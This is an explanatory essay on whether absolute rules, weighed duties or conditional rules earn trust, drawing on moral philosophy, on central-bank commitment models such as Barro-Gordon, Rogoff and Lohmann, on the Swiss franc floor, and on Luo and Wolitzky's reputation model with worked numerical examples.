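The absolutist could apply his threshold to all his acts together instead of to each one. Huemer replies that the standard of proof in a criminal trial would then depend on the jury's past convictions. A new jury might need to be 95% sure of a defendant's guilt, while a jury that had already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence would need to be 99% sure (0.96 × 0.99 is about 0.95). Two defendants could then receive different verdicts on identical evidence.

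*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends the threshold by basing duties on what each individual is entitled to object to. If the two remarks concern different friends' secrets, each friend faces only a 4% risk and neither can object to the other's risk. The risks from two remarks about the same secret would still add up. Huemer also argues that a limit on each person's risk can lead to terrible decisions. Suppose the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a war, saving many more lives than he takes, by shooting one man or destroying a city. He may not shoot the man if there is a 10.1% chance that the man is an innocent non-combatant, but he may destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, killing a million innocent people for certain, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

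Tarsney replies that we should judge each choice separately and give no independent verdict on the pair. He also answers the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose you have a ticket to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house, and you would enjoy the game more than painting. If promises are absolute, keeping one is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any disappointment. When the chance that you promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so nobody has a good reason to choose the game. If the chance is 49%, the game is more likely than painting to turn out at least as well as enjoying the game without breaking a promise, so this argument no longer rules it out.

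The 50% threshold is only a minimum, since hardly anyone would want a judge to convict people who are 51% likely to be guilty. Tarsney also admits that his treatment of pairs has an odd result. You may shoot both skiers with a single bullet if you could have shot them separately, but not if using one bullet for both is your only option.

Tarsney thinks any absolutist who accepts some risk will have to object at a point that seems strange. Suppose an agent may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand agents may each do so, and it seems that one agent may do so a thousand times, or all at once by pressing a single button. Now suppose the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and the agent is told their names. An absolutist who hasn't objected by this point has accepted killing ten known innocents to save ten thousand people. Tarsney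 thinks it least implausible to object when a thousand separate choices become one.

Other philosophers have changed the decision theory instead. In an example from Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority*, a doctor must choose between three medicines that would cure a fatal disease but might kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If a death counts as infinitely bad, all three are equally bad on average, because infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity. Smith measures lives and lesser goods on separate scales, so the doctor can compare the risks of death directly. He also lets people ignore very small risks, which stops a minute chance of death from overriding everything else. He credits both ideas to Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2017), which argues that absolute priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

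Small risks add up if people take enough of them. Smith therefore proposes to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. If each of two remarks would reveal the secret only through a freak coincidence, it would also take a freak coincidence for the pair to reveal it, so the confidant could talk about the weather as often as he liked. But his friend would have to trust his sense of what is abnormal, so she would be relying on his judgement even under an absolute rule.

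### Ross's duties and the problems of weighing

W. D. Ross gave the best-known account of how a person can have several duties, none of them absolute. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs and not harming others. A person should fulfil each one unless it conflicts with a weightier one. Ross thought a person should miss a trivial appointment with a friend to prevent a serious accident. But he also thought a person should normally keep a promise even if breaking it would do slightly more good, such as 1,001 units instead of 1,000.

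Huemer points out that duties with finite weights avoid the problem of risk. If a duty has weight W and an act has a probability p of breaking it, the reason against the act has weight p × W. Suppose revealing a secret counts as −20, and each of two remarks does 1 unit of good but has a 4% chance of revealing a different secret. Each remark is worth 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, and the two together are worth 0.4. So if the confidant may make each remark, he may make both.

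However, Ross gave no formula for the weights and thought that people have to judge each case for themselves. Someone who follows him is therefore closer to a confidant with discretion than to the weighing agent.

The weighing agent states a method, but his standards may still drift without any obvious breach. Suppose he scores harms out of 100 and discloses a secret only if silence would cause a harm of at least 50. After each disclosure, he decides that a slightly smaller harm is close enough and lowers the level by 5%. After 14 disclosures, the level is below 25. Each decision looks consistent with the last, but a friend who confided in him at the beginning has lost about half the protection he promised her. He could prevent this by applying the level in force when she confided.

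He may also face values that he can't compare. Suppose his friend carries a gene for a serious illness and doesn't want her brother, who is planning to have children, to know. The confidant can't rank loyalty to her above or below her brother's interest in knowing. The two don't seem exactly equal either, because then any small extra reason to tell the brother would settle the matter, and it doesn't. Joseph Raz took this resistance to small improvements as the mark of incomparable values. If the confidant's only rule is to follow the weightier reason, he has no answer. He can add a default of staying silent unless the reasons for speaking are clearly weightier. His friend can then predict what he will do, although her brother will lose every unclear case.

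Threshold deontology, also known as moderate deontology, is a compromise between weighing and absolute rules. A person keeps a rule until doing so would cause more than a certain amount of harm, and past that point acts to limit the harm. Cook prefers this kind of view to absolutism. But wherever the threshold is, some very similar cases will fall on opposite sides of it. If the confidant speaks only to protect at least five people from serious injury, he stays silent when four are at risk, and anyone who wants him to talk has a reason to find a fifth person at risk.

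A higher threshold can reduce these arguments. Suppose people's estimates of harm differ by up to 10 points out of 100. They may then disagree about any secret between 40 and 60 if the threshold is 50, or between 80 and 100 if it is 90. If 20% of secrets fall in the lower range and 1% in the higher one, raising the threshold makes disputes twenty times rarer. But the weighing agent then behaves almost like an absolute agent, staying silent about many harms he would have prevented at the lower threshold.

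### Can someone who always acts for the best make a promise?

A person who always does whatever has the best results gives a promise no weight of its own. D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that promises between such people would be useless if they all knew how the others reasoned.

Suppose one of them promises to help a friend move house on Saturday. His help will do 5 units of good if she has packed and hired a van, and none if she hasn't. He could do 3 units of good by working at a food bank instead, so he should help her only if the chance that she has prepared is above 0.6. But she will prepare only if she expects him to come, and she knows that he will come only if he expects her to have prepared. The promise doesn't change what his help would achieve, so neither has any reason to start expecting anything of the other. Hodgson thought the same problem would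 make their statements about facts useless.

David Lewis replied in "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (1972) that Hodgson had shown only that these expectations don't follow from rationality and good intentions alone, and that they are still consistent with both. If the friend expects help and prepares, the best thing he can do is come, so she was right to expect him; if she expects nothing, he does best to stay away. They can settle on the better outcome by using other knowledge, such as the fact that people who said they would come have usually come. Lewis imagined two people in separate rooms who must press buttons of the same colour to get a good result. One receives a message that the other has pressed red. It would be absurd for him to ignore the message just because he knows that the sender cares only about results.

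Lewis's reply explains why she can believe the promise, but it doesn't make the promise binding. If a job worth 6 comes up on Saturday morning, the helper will take it and not come. A weighing agent who gives the promise a weight of 4 would still come, because helping her is worth 5 + 4, or 9. He would also choose her over the food bank even if he thought she hadn't prepared, since the promise's weight of 4 exceeds the food bank's 3. She can therefore expect him to come without first working out what he expects of her, which avoids Hodgson's circle.

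### What the friend can rely on

Suppose the weighing agent has made no special provision for threats. A friend with a secret could expect the following from him, from an absolute agent, and from someone who always acts for the best.

| Situation | Absolute agent | Weighing agent | Someone who always acts for the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer offers money | Silent | Silent | Sells if the money would do enough good |
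| Silence would cause a minor harm | Silent | Silent | Speaks if that does slightly more good |
| Silence would cause a serious harm | Silent | Speaks | Speaks if that does more good |
| The harm is close to the weighing agent's threshold | Silent | Hard to predict | Speaks if that does more good |
| Someone threatens a third party to get the secret | Silent | Speaks if he believes the threat | Speaks unless giving in would encourage worse threats |
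| The friend collapses and paramedics need the secret | Silent | Speaks | Speaks |

If a ruthless person wants the friend's secret, the friend should tell it to the absolute agent. If the secret is a medical condition that might one day leave her unconscious, she should tell the weighing agent. Someone who always acts for the best might sell the secret to pay for another person's treatment.

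## Fixed rules and conditional rules in monetary policy

Central banks also make promises that they may later want to break. A bank that promises low inflation hopes that people will set wages to match, but once they have, it can raise employment by allowing a little more inflation. It may also have honest reasons to let inflation move, since responding to a recession reduces the damage. The public relies on the bank much as the friend relies on her confidant. Economists have worked out the drawbacks of both fixed and conditional promises.

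### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at every moment than by sticking to one it chose in advance. Suppose nobody ought to build on a certain flood plain. If people believed the government would never build levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once houses are standing, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build, and army engineers then put up the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who foresaw this would invest less in inventing.

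A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan at the outset but no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. The government in these examples is neither selfish nor short-sighted, but like the woman in the toxin puzzle, it would benefit if others expected it to do something it will later have no reason to do.

*Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) applied the idea to inflation. Unexpected inflation can lower unemployment, and it reduces the real value of government debt. The United States owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so each 1% of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. By comparison, the government earned about $8 billion that year from the Federal Reserve's creation of money. But people who understand the government's temptation to inflate come to expect the inflation, and then it brings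 no benefit.

### What each policy costs

Write π for inflation, πᵉ for the inflation people expect, and y for output compared with its normal level. The bank wants to keep down the loss

π² + λ(y − k)², where y = π − πᵉ + u.

The weight on output is λ. The bank wants output to be k above normal, perhaps because taxes discourage people from working, and this is the source of its temptation. The shock u has mean zero and variance σ². People set wages, which fixes πᵉ, before the shock arrives, and the bank chooses π after seeing the shock.

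If the bank always keeps inflation at zero and people believe it, output is simply u. The average loss is λ(σ² + k²).

A bank with discretion chooses afresh each time:

1. It takes πᵉ as given and minimises the loss, which leads it to choose π = λ(πᵉ + k − u)/(1 + λ).
2. People know this, so on average πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ), which gives πᵉ = λk.
3. Inflation is therefore λk − λu/(1 + λ), and output is u/(1 + λ).
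4. The average loss is λ(1 + λ)k² + λσ²/(1 + λ).

The bank could instead commit to the conditional rule π = −λu/(1 + λ). It then responds to shocks exactly as a bank with discretion does, but without the extra inflation λk. If people believe the bank will follow the rule, they expect zero inflation, and the loss is λk² + λσ²/(1 + λ).

With λ and k both equal to 1, the losses are:

| | Small shocks (σ² = 1) | Large shocks (σ² = 4) |
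|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation always | 2 | 5 |
| Discretion | 2.5 | 4 |
| Conditional rule, believed | 1.5 | 3 |

Zero inflation is better than discretion unless the shocks are large enough that σ² exceeds (1 + λ)k², which is 2 here. The conditional rule, if believed, is better than both for shocks of any size.

A bank with discretion applies the same weights by the same method every time, and anyone could publish its formula. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, Barro and Gordon (1981) therefore treat discretion as a kind of rule, one that guarantees nothing about future behaviour. The problem with discretion is that the bank's formula includes k, so the bank gives weight to the gain from surprising people. The conditional rule responds only to u and leaves out k, much as the weighing agent's method leaves out a buyer's money.

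The conditional rule can do better than the fixed rule even if people don't fully believe it. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model partial credibility as a constant chance that the bank will abandon its plan. In the example, if the bank has a chance a of acting with discretion in any period, expected inflation is a/(2 − a) and the loss is σ²/2 + 2/(2 − a). With small shocks, the loss is about 1.61 when a is one-fifth, and it reaches 2, the loss under a perfectly believed zero-inflation rule, only when a is two-thirds. If the bank were equally likely to abandon either rule, the conditional one would never be worse. These figures assume that the chance of a breach doesn't depend on the shock, though a bank is probably most likely to abandon its rule in a crisis.

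Some central bankers deny that the temptation exists. Lengwiler and Orphanides (1999), in *Optimal Discretion*, quote Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, who wrote that he "never once witnessed nor experienced this temptation". If he is right, k is zero. Discretion then works as well as the conditional rule, and a fixed rule only makes shocks more damaging. Lengwiler and Orphanides drop the temptation from their model but let inflation persist from one period to the next. In that model, a bank with a good reputation does best to keep its discretion while inflation is near its target and to adopt a rule once inflation passes a certain level. If people doubt its resolve, it should adopt the rule sooner.

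### When the public can't see the shock

Reputation might keep a central bank to its rule. In Barro and Gordon's model, if the bank breaks its rule, people expect the discretionary inflation rate for one period and then trust the bank again. This threat is too weak to support zero inflation, because the gain from cheating now equals the loss from the punishment next period, and the bank discounts that loss. The threat can support a rate between zero and the discretionary rate. If inflation under discretion would be 10% and the bank values next period at 0.9 of this one, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is 10% × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.5%. If it values next period at 0.5 of this one, the lowest rate is about 3.3%.

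This requires people to recognise cheating when it happens. Canzoneri (1984), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, studies a central bank that knows something the public doesn't. Oh and Garfinkel (1990), in *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information*, use a close variant in which the bank has a private forecast of the demand for money. People later see what happened to demand, but not what the bank had forecast, so they can't tell an honest mistake from a lie.

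The conditional rule in the example fails for this reason. Suppose people see inflation and the bank's statement about the shock, but can't check the statement. If they expect zero inflation, the bank would like to choose inflation of λ(k − u)/(1 + λ). It can do this and still appear to follow the rule by reporting a shock of u − k instead of u. If k is 1, for example, it reports every shock as 1 worse than it was. People foresee the exaggeration and expect inflation of λk, so the bank has the same losses as under discretion. Even a law requiring the bank to follow the rule wouldn't help if it relied on the bank's own report.

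Lengwiler and Orphanides conclude that a policy the public can't verify shouldn't count as a rule. That definition is too strict, since a bank could sincerely follow such a policy. But the public couldn't distinguish it from discretion. A fixed rule for money growth avoids this problem because anyone can check it. Oh and Garfinkel find that the bank is better off with such a rule if the temptation is large and its private forecasts wouldn't have helped it much. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) propose a less rigid answer, a legal cap on inflation below which the bank may do as it likes.

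A central bank under a fixed rule can still give people believable information about its forecast, as long as it is vague. In Oh and Garfinkel's model, higher demand for money means lower inflation, and the bank wants people to expect slightly less inflation than is coming. Suppose its forecast of demand is equally likely to be anywhere from −4 to 4, and it wants output to be 1 above normal. Nobody would believe an exact figure, but people can believe a statement that the forecast is below −2 or above it. If the forecast is −3 and the bank truthfully says it is below −2, people guess −3 and output is normal on average, which is 1 less than the bank wants. If the bank instead claims the forecast is above −2, people guess 1 and output rises to 4 above normal, which is 3 more than it wants, so it does better by telling the truth.

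### Appointing a conservative banker

A government can also delegate the decision to someone with different priorities. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. Everyone knows that he will choose low inflation because he prefers it, so he needs no rule.

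In the example, society puts a weight of 1 on output. Give the banker a weight of b instead. He chooses inflation of b − bu/(1 + b), and society's loss is

1 + b² + σ²(1 + b²)/(1 + b)².

When σ² is 1, the best banker has a b of about 0.31, and the loss is 1.73. This is lower than the loss under zero inflation (2) or discretion (2.5), but higher than under a believed conditional rule (1.5). When σ² is 4, the best b rises to about 0.53 and the loss is 3.47. Rogoff showed that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A banker who cared only about inflation would produce the same result as the zero-inflation rule.

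His preferences make output fall further when the economy is hit hard. If u is −4, a banker who shared society's priorities would let output fall by 2, but the banker with a b of 0.31 lets it fall by about 3.1 because he dislikes the inflation that would limit the fall.

Lars Svensson suggested a way round this in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. He proposed leaving the banker's weight on output unchanged but setting his inflation target below the rate society wants by exactly the usual bias. In the example, society wants zero inflation, so the banker gets a target of −1. The temptation adds 1, so inflation averages zero, and he responds fully to shocks. This reproduces the conditional rule, at least in the simple case where a shock's effect on output doesn't last. But the banker misses his official target by 1 on average, and for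 the scheme to work, people have to believe that he minds missing it.

Either way, the public has to know the central banker's motives and trust the government not to interfere, though in a severe recession the government would be glad to replace him. Lohmann observes that Rogoff in effect treats the political cost of overriding a central bank as infinite, while Posen treats it as zero. She thinks the cost is somewhere in between.

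### Escape clauses with a price

Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model lets the government override a conservative central banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times, the government leaves his decisions alone. When a shock is extreme enough to make overriding him worthwhile, he responds more than he would like so that the government doesn't override him.

A penalty of this kind can make an exception believable even if nobody outside the bank can see the shock. Suppose λ and k are still 1, and u is −3 in a quarter of periods (the bad ones) and 1 in the rest, so that σ² is 3. Society's average loss is then 4 under zero inflation, 3.5 under discretion and 2.5 under the believed conditional rule. Now suppose the bank must keep inflation at zero unless it accepts a personal penalty of 5 for the freedom to choose. If people expect it to accept the penalty only in bad periods, they expect inflation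 of 4/7. The freedom to choose reduces the bank's loss, before the penalty, by (πᵉ + 1 − u)²/2, which is about 10.4 in a bad period and 0.16 in a good one. The bank therefore accepts the penalty only in bad periods, as people expect, and society's average loss is about 2.86. People can infer from the bank's choice that the shock was bad, because the penalty would exceed the benefit in a good period.

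A penalty of 20 would stop the bank from ever escaping, and the loss would rise to 4. A penalty of 0.3 is too small because it allows two outcomes, and the bank can't choose between them because the outcome depends on what people expect. The bank may escape only in bad periods if that is what people expect. But if they expect it to escape every time, they expect inflation of 1, and escaping in a good period is then worth 0.5, which exceeds the penalty. The bank therefore escapes every time, and the loss is 3.5.

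*Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) found that the bad outcomes can be much worse than this. Obstfeld analysed a government that fixes its exchange rate but can devalue at a political cost, as members of the European Monetary System could. The cost, like a salary cut, has to fall on the policymakers and not on society. To measure each arrangement, he calculated how much larger the shocks would have to be under an ideal commitment to do the same damage.

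When the temptation was small and the government was fairly reluctant to accommodate expected inflation, the best escape clause scored 26%, compared with 32% for discretion and 41% for a permanently fixed exchange rate (lower is better). With twice the temptation and a more accommodating government, the fixed rate scored 100% and the best escape clause scored 87%, with a 13% chance of devaluation in each period. But the same penalty could also lead to two other outcomes, which scored 240% and 329%. In the worst one, people were so sure of a devaluation that they set very high wages, and the government nearly always devalued to prevent the unemployment those wages would have caused.

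A country can suffer from such expectations even while its exchange rate holds. Obstfeld thought this was probably true of Italy. In 1989 its labour costs per unit of output rose by 6.3%, compared with 2.6% in the European Community as a whole, and its unemployment rate was 12.0% against 9.6%. He acknowledged that Italy's large public debt also damaged its credibility, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the escape clause.

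His results are a serious objection to relying on penalties alone, but they don't show that exceptions are always dangerous. The danger arises because the government in his model decides for itself when to devalue, accepting a penalty if it does, and people's fears of devaluation change its decision. If the government could bind itself to devalue only after a shock of a given size that others could measure, those fears would not affect whether it devalued.

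### The Swiss franc floor

On 6 September 2011, the Swiss National Bank announced that it would no longer let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and was prepared to buy foreign currency in unlimited quantities. Investors had been buying francs as a refuge from the euro crisis, and Swiss exporters were struggling. The promise was plausible because the bank could create as many francs as it needed. It bought 188 billion francs' worth of foreign currency in 2012, and the floor held for more than three years.

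The Swiss National Bank ended its cap on the franc's value against the euro without warning on 15 January 2015, three days after its vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, had called the cap a cornerstone of Swiss monetary policy. The euro fell below one franc within minutes, and Swiss shares lost almost 9% that day. The bank lost about 50 billion francs in the first half of the year, mostly because the foreign currency it had bought had lost value.

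In *Toward Removal of the Swiss Franc Cap*, Mirkov, Pozdeev and Söderlind (2016) used the prices of currency options to test whether traders had expected the bank to abandon its exchange-rate floor. These prices would have shifted if traders had begun to expect a large move, but they did not change significantly in the run-up to the announcement. The paper also found that the bank's statements defending the floor were associated with less uncertainty about the exchange rate. People were unprepared for the change because they had believed a promise that sounded absolute.

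The Swiss National Bank had in fact kept an unstated exception to its floor under the euro. The European Central Bank was about to start buying government bonds on a large scale, which was likely to weaken the euro, and holding the floor would have required ever larger purchases. If the bank had stated the exception, exporters and borrowers would have known that the floor could go, but speculators would also have known when to attack it. Some conditional policies fail if all their conditions are published. If the bank had promised to hold the floor until its reserves reached some figure, traders would have sold it euros as the figure approached, and the floor would have ended sooner.

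Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argued that policymakers hold back from strong commitments because breaking them has worse consequences. The Swiss National Bank made a strong commitment to its exchange rate floor, benefited from it for three years, and then suffered the consequences of breaking it. We can't tell from one episode whether a weaker promise would have served the bank better, since a floor that people doubted might have failed in the first months.

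### Do single mandates anchor expectations better?

The European Central Bank has price stability as its primary objective and may pursue others only if they don't conflict with it. American law tells the Federal Reserve to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, without ranking them. If weighing two goals makes a central bank less believable, long-term inflation expectations should move more in response to passing news in the United States than in the euro area.

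Early studies found that inflation targets helped anchor long-run inflation expectations. Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010), in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, compared yields on ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds to measure the compensation investors wanted for inflation many years ahead. This compensation moved when economic data surprised the markets in the United States, but not in Sweden, which had an inflation target. In Britain it moved only until the Bank of England gained its independence in 1997. Beechey, Johannsen and Levin (2011), in *Are Long-Run Inflation Expectations Anchored More Firmly in the Euro Area Than in the United States?*, used similar market data and surveys of forecasters. They found that expectations were reasonably well anchored in both places, but more firmly in the euro area, and that forecasters disagreed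 far more about long-run inflation in the United States.

The number of goals is only one possible explanation. The Federal Reserve announced no numerical inflation target until January 2012, so its mandate was vaguer as well as broader. Forecasters may have disagreed because it hadn't told them what figure it was aiming for. The British comparison avoids differences between countries, but the 1997 reform changed who set interest rates. Investors' compensation for inflation also includes a risk premium, which can change even when their inflation expectations don't.

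The inflation that began in 2021 was a harder test, peaking at 9.1% in the United States in June 2022 and at 10.6% in the euro area that October. Late in 2022, forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank expected longer-term inflation of about 2.2%, close to the bank's 2% target. Those surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia expected consumer prices to rise by nearly 3% a year over the next ten years. Most of this gap may be due to differences in what the surveys asked. The American average included the high inflation of the first year or two, and it was based on a price index that usually rises faster than the one the Federal Reserve targets.

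The shocks also differed, with gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine contributing more to inflation in Europe and strong demand contributing more in America. The Federal Reserve had also announced in 2020 that it would sometimes aim for inflation above 2% to make up for earlier shortfalls, a policy it dropped in August 2025. A reader of the forecasts can't separate the effect of that policy from the effect of the Fed having two goals.

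Household surveys from 2025 do not clearly count against the dual mandate, because two American surveys gave very different results. In April, Americans questioned by the University of Michigan expected inflation of 4.4% a year over the next five to ten years, while consumers in the euro area expected about 2.1% five years ahead. New tariffs had just alarmed many of the Americans surveyed, and their answers differed sharply by political party. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked households a similar question that month, and the median answer was 2.7%. The two American results were 1.7 percentage points apart, compared with about 0.6 points between the New York and euro-area results.

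## How a record earns trust when the reasons for exceptions are unseen

A central bank that lets inflation rise only after a bad shock gets little credit for its restraint if the public can't see the shock. An agent who weighs whether to keep each secret has the same problem when his friends learn that he disclosed one but not whether anybody was in danger.

### Three policies with the same record

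Suppose a fifth of the secrets a confidant hears reveal a serious danger. If he discloses exactly those, he discloses 20% of what he hears. A confidant who discloses a random fifth of his secrets has the same record, and so does one who passes on a fifth of what he hears, all of it harmless gossip, and never warns anybody.

A friend who has accepted the weighing agent's terms still gains 1 from proper handling and loses 4 from a breach. Out of 100 secrets, the three confidants do the following:

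| Policy | Dangerous secrets disclosed | Harmless secrets disclosed | Handled properly | Value of confiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives warnings only | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 100% | 1 |
| Discloses at random | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 68% | −0.6 |
| Leaks gossip only | 0 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 60% | −1 |

She should confide in the first confidant and say nothing to the other two, but if she can only count disclosures, she can't tell which of the three she has. Economists call this an identification problem. A longer record doesn't solve it, because after ten thousand secrets she would know his disclosure rate very accurately but still not know his policy.

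The standard results on noisy records are little help here because they guarantee a patient trustee only what he would earn if trustors drew the least favourable conclusion that fits his record. In this case, trustors could conclude that he leaks gossip, and then nobody would confide in him.

Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*, worked out when trustors can rule out the unfavourable explanations for exceptions. In their model, a long-lived player privately observes the circumstances in each period and then acts. Each period he faces a new partner, who can see all his past actions but none of the past circumstances. He may be a commitment type, or a rational player who does whatever benefits him most over time. The partners don't know which he is, but they know what a rational player in his position would gain from each action, and they can use this to work out how he is likely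 to have used his exceptions.

### Fighting only when attacked

Luo and Wolitzky begin with deterrence, where an exception to peaceful behaviour is central to the policy. They quote Schelling's remark that the threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes he won't be shot if he stops.

A defender faces a series of neighbours, each of whom decides whether to attack. The defender receives a report of what his neighbour has done, which is correct with probability p, and then either holds back or fights. His payoffs depend on the report:

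| | Report of peace | Report of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 1 | y |
| Fights | x | 0 |

Both x and y lie between 0 and 1, so at any given moment the defender would rather not fight. A neighbour gets 1 if both sides are peaceful, 1 + g if he attacks and the defender doesn't fight, and 0 if he attacks and the defender fights. If the neighbour keeps the peace and the defender fights him anyway, he loses l. So the neighbour does better by attacking unless the defender is sufficiently more likely to fight an attacking neighbour than a peaceful one.

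An absolute rule, whether to always fight or never fight, gives the defender's neighbours no reason to keep the peace in this game. He needs them to believe that he fights after a report of an attack and at no other time. If reports are right 90% of the time, this policy would earn him 0.9 on average, because his neighbours would keep the peace and he would fight only after the 10% of reports that were wrong. If he never fights and everyone attacks, he earns 0.1 + 0.9y, or 0.46 when y is 0.4.

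Later neighbours see how often he has fought but not the reports. Luo and Wolitzky show that his prospects depend on x + y:

- If x + y is less than 1, a sufficiently patient defender earns at least about 0.9 in every equilibrium, however small the chance neighbours initially give to his being committed.
- If x + y is more than 1 and that initial chance is small, he earns only about 0.46, however patient he is.

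He gives up 1 − x if he fights after a report of peace, and y if he fights after a report of an attack. If x is 0.3 and y is 0.4, he gives up 0.7 by fighting on a quiet day and 0.4 by fighting after an attack. So if he wants to keep up a record of fighting a certain share of the time, he saves 0.3 whenever he moves a fight from a quiet day to the day of an attack. Nobody can detect the switch, so it doesn't hurt his reputation. Neighbours can therefore infer that his fights were answers to attacks.

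If x rises to 0.8, perhaps because he enjoys raiding peaceful neighbours, he loses 0.2 by fighting when no one has attacked him and still loses 0.4 by fighting after an attack. He can therefore keep up the same record with the smallest loss by picking fights with peaceful neighbours, who work this out and attack him.

### The policy he would choose anyway

Luo and Wolitzky define a "confound" as any other policy that produces the same record as the promised one. The promised policy is "confound-defeating" if a rational agent would strictly prefer it to every confound. Under such a policy, an agent who has decided how often to make exceptions has no reason to make them anywhere except where he promised to.

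Finding the agent's preferred policy among those with the same record is an optimal transport problem. In the classic version, there are piles of earth and holes to fill, all of fixed size, and the problem is to decide which earth goes into which hole so that the total cost of moving it is lowest. Here the piles are circumstances, the holes are actions, and the aim is to match them to maximize the agent's total payoff.

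For the confidant, there are 20 dangerous secrets and 80 harmless ones to match with 20 disclosures and 80 silences. Write d for what he gains by disclosing a dangerous secret instead of keeping it, and h for what he gains by disclosing a harmless one. If he uses k of his 20 disclosures on harmless secrets, he has to keep quiet about k dangers, and his total payoff changes by

k × (h − d).

If d is larger than h, every such swap leaves him worse off, so the best k is 0 and the promised policy is the only solution. If h is larger, the best k is 20, and he leaks gossip and never warns anybody. If they are equal, he doesn't care how he uses his disclosures, so friends can't rule out the swaps and the policy fails the test.

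With more circumstances and actions, an agent might rearrange several at once, so the test has to cover chains of swaps. A policy passes if every such chain would leave the agent worse off, a property called strict cyclical monotonicity. The test is simpler in the common case where circumstances and actions can both be ranked, and a higher action becomes more attractive relative to a lower one as circumstances rise. Luo and Wolitzky prove that a policy is then confound-defeating exactly when it is monotone, meaning that higher circumstances never lead to lower actions.

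For example, if the confidant scores dangers from 0 to 100 and cares more about warning of worse dangers, any rule of the form "disclose above this score" passes. A rule to disclose moderate dangers but not the worst ones fails.

Exceptions only have to be more attractive to the agent, or less unattractive, when they are warranted than when they aren't. He doesn't have to enjoy making the warranted ones. The defender, for example, loses something every time he fights.

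Luo and Wolitzky's other opening example is a trust game about a seafood restaurant. Each day the catch is equally likely to be good or bad, and the chef sees it before deciding whether to cook carefully. A customer gains 2 from good fish cooked carefully and loses 1 from any other meal, so she wants to eat there only if a good, carefully cooked meal is likely enough. She knows from past customers how often the chef takes care, but not whether the fish was good on those days. Suppose taking care lowers the chef's payoff by 1 when the catch is good.

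If care costs the chef more than 1 when the catch is bad, customers can infer that he saves it for good fish. A patient chef then earns at least about 1.5, the average of 1 on good days and 2 on bad days, when he is paid without making the effort. If care costs less than 1 when the catch is bad, he loses this guarantee. Customers who think he is unlikely to be committed to the policy may suspect him of taking care over bad fish to keep up his record, and he may earn almost nothing.

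A very small difference in preferences can determine whether someone's record earns trust. Suppose a prosecutor who only wants convictions recommends verdicts to a series of judges. The judges see how often past prosecutions ended in a recommendation to convict, but they never learn who was guilty. If the prosecutor is equally willing to convict the guilty and the innocent, he fails the test for earning trust through his record. Luo and Wolitzky show that he passes if he is even slightly reluctant to recommend convicting an innocent person.

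Passing doesn't make the prosecutor fair, however. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and judges convict whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best policy is to recommend conviction for all the guilty and for almost as many innocent people, which gets close to 60% of defendants convicted. The policy is monotone, so he can earn a reputation for it. That reputation lets judges predict what he does, but it secures the outcome he would most like to commit to, not the one they would choose.

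### How long learning takes

To prove their main result, Luo and Wolitzky imagine that a rational agent copies the committed type in every period, and then work out the least he could earn. The argument has four steps:

1. Trustors learn how often he takes each action. They always give some weight to the committed type, so their forecasts can't stay far from what that type does.
2. They rule out other commitment types, whose actions have different frequencies.
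3. They now think he is either the committed type or a rational agent who acts with the right frequencies. If a rational agent were using a different policy, he could make a swap that raised his payoff today without changing his record, so it couldn't hurt him later. In equilibrium he never passes up such a gain, so he too must be following something very close to the promised policy.
4. They respond as they would if they were sure of the policy. If he is patient enough, the early periods hardly affect his average payoff.

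The first step comes with a limit. As before, μ₀ is trustors' initial belief in the committed type. Write η for the largest forecasting error that can be ignored. The expected number of periods in which their forecast of his conduct is off by more than η is less than

−2 log(μ₀) / η².

For a starting belief of 0.05 and an η of 0.1, this comes to 2 × 3.00 / 0.01, or about 600 periods.

The formula follows from a limit on the trustors' total forecasting error. Trustors gave the committed type a starting probability of μ₀, so whatever he does, they must have given it at least μ₀ times its true probability. Their errors over all periods, measured in logarithms, therefore add up to at most −log(μ₀) on average, which is about 3 here. Each forecast that is off by more than η adds at least η²/2, or 0.005, to that total, so there can be at most about 3 / 0.005 = 600 such forecasts on average.

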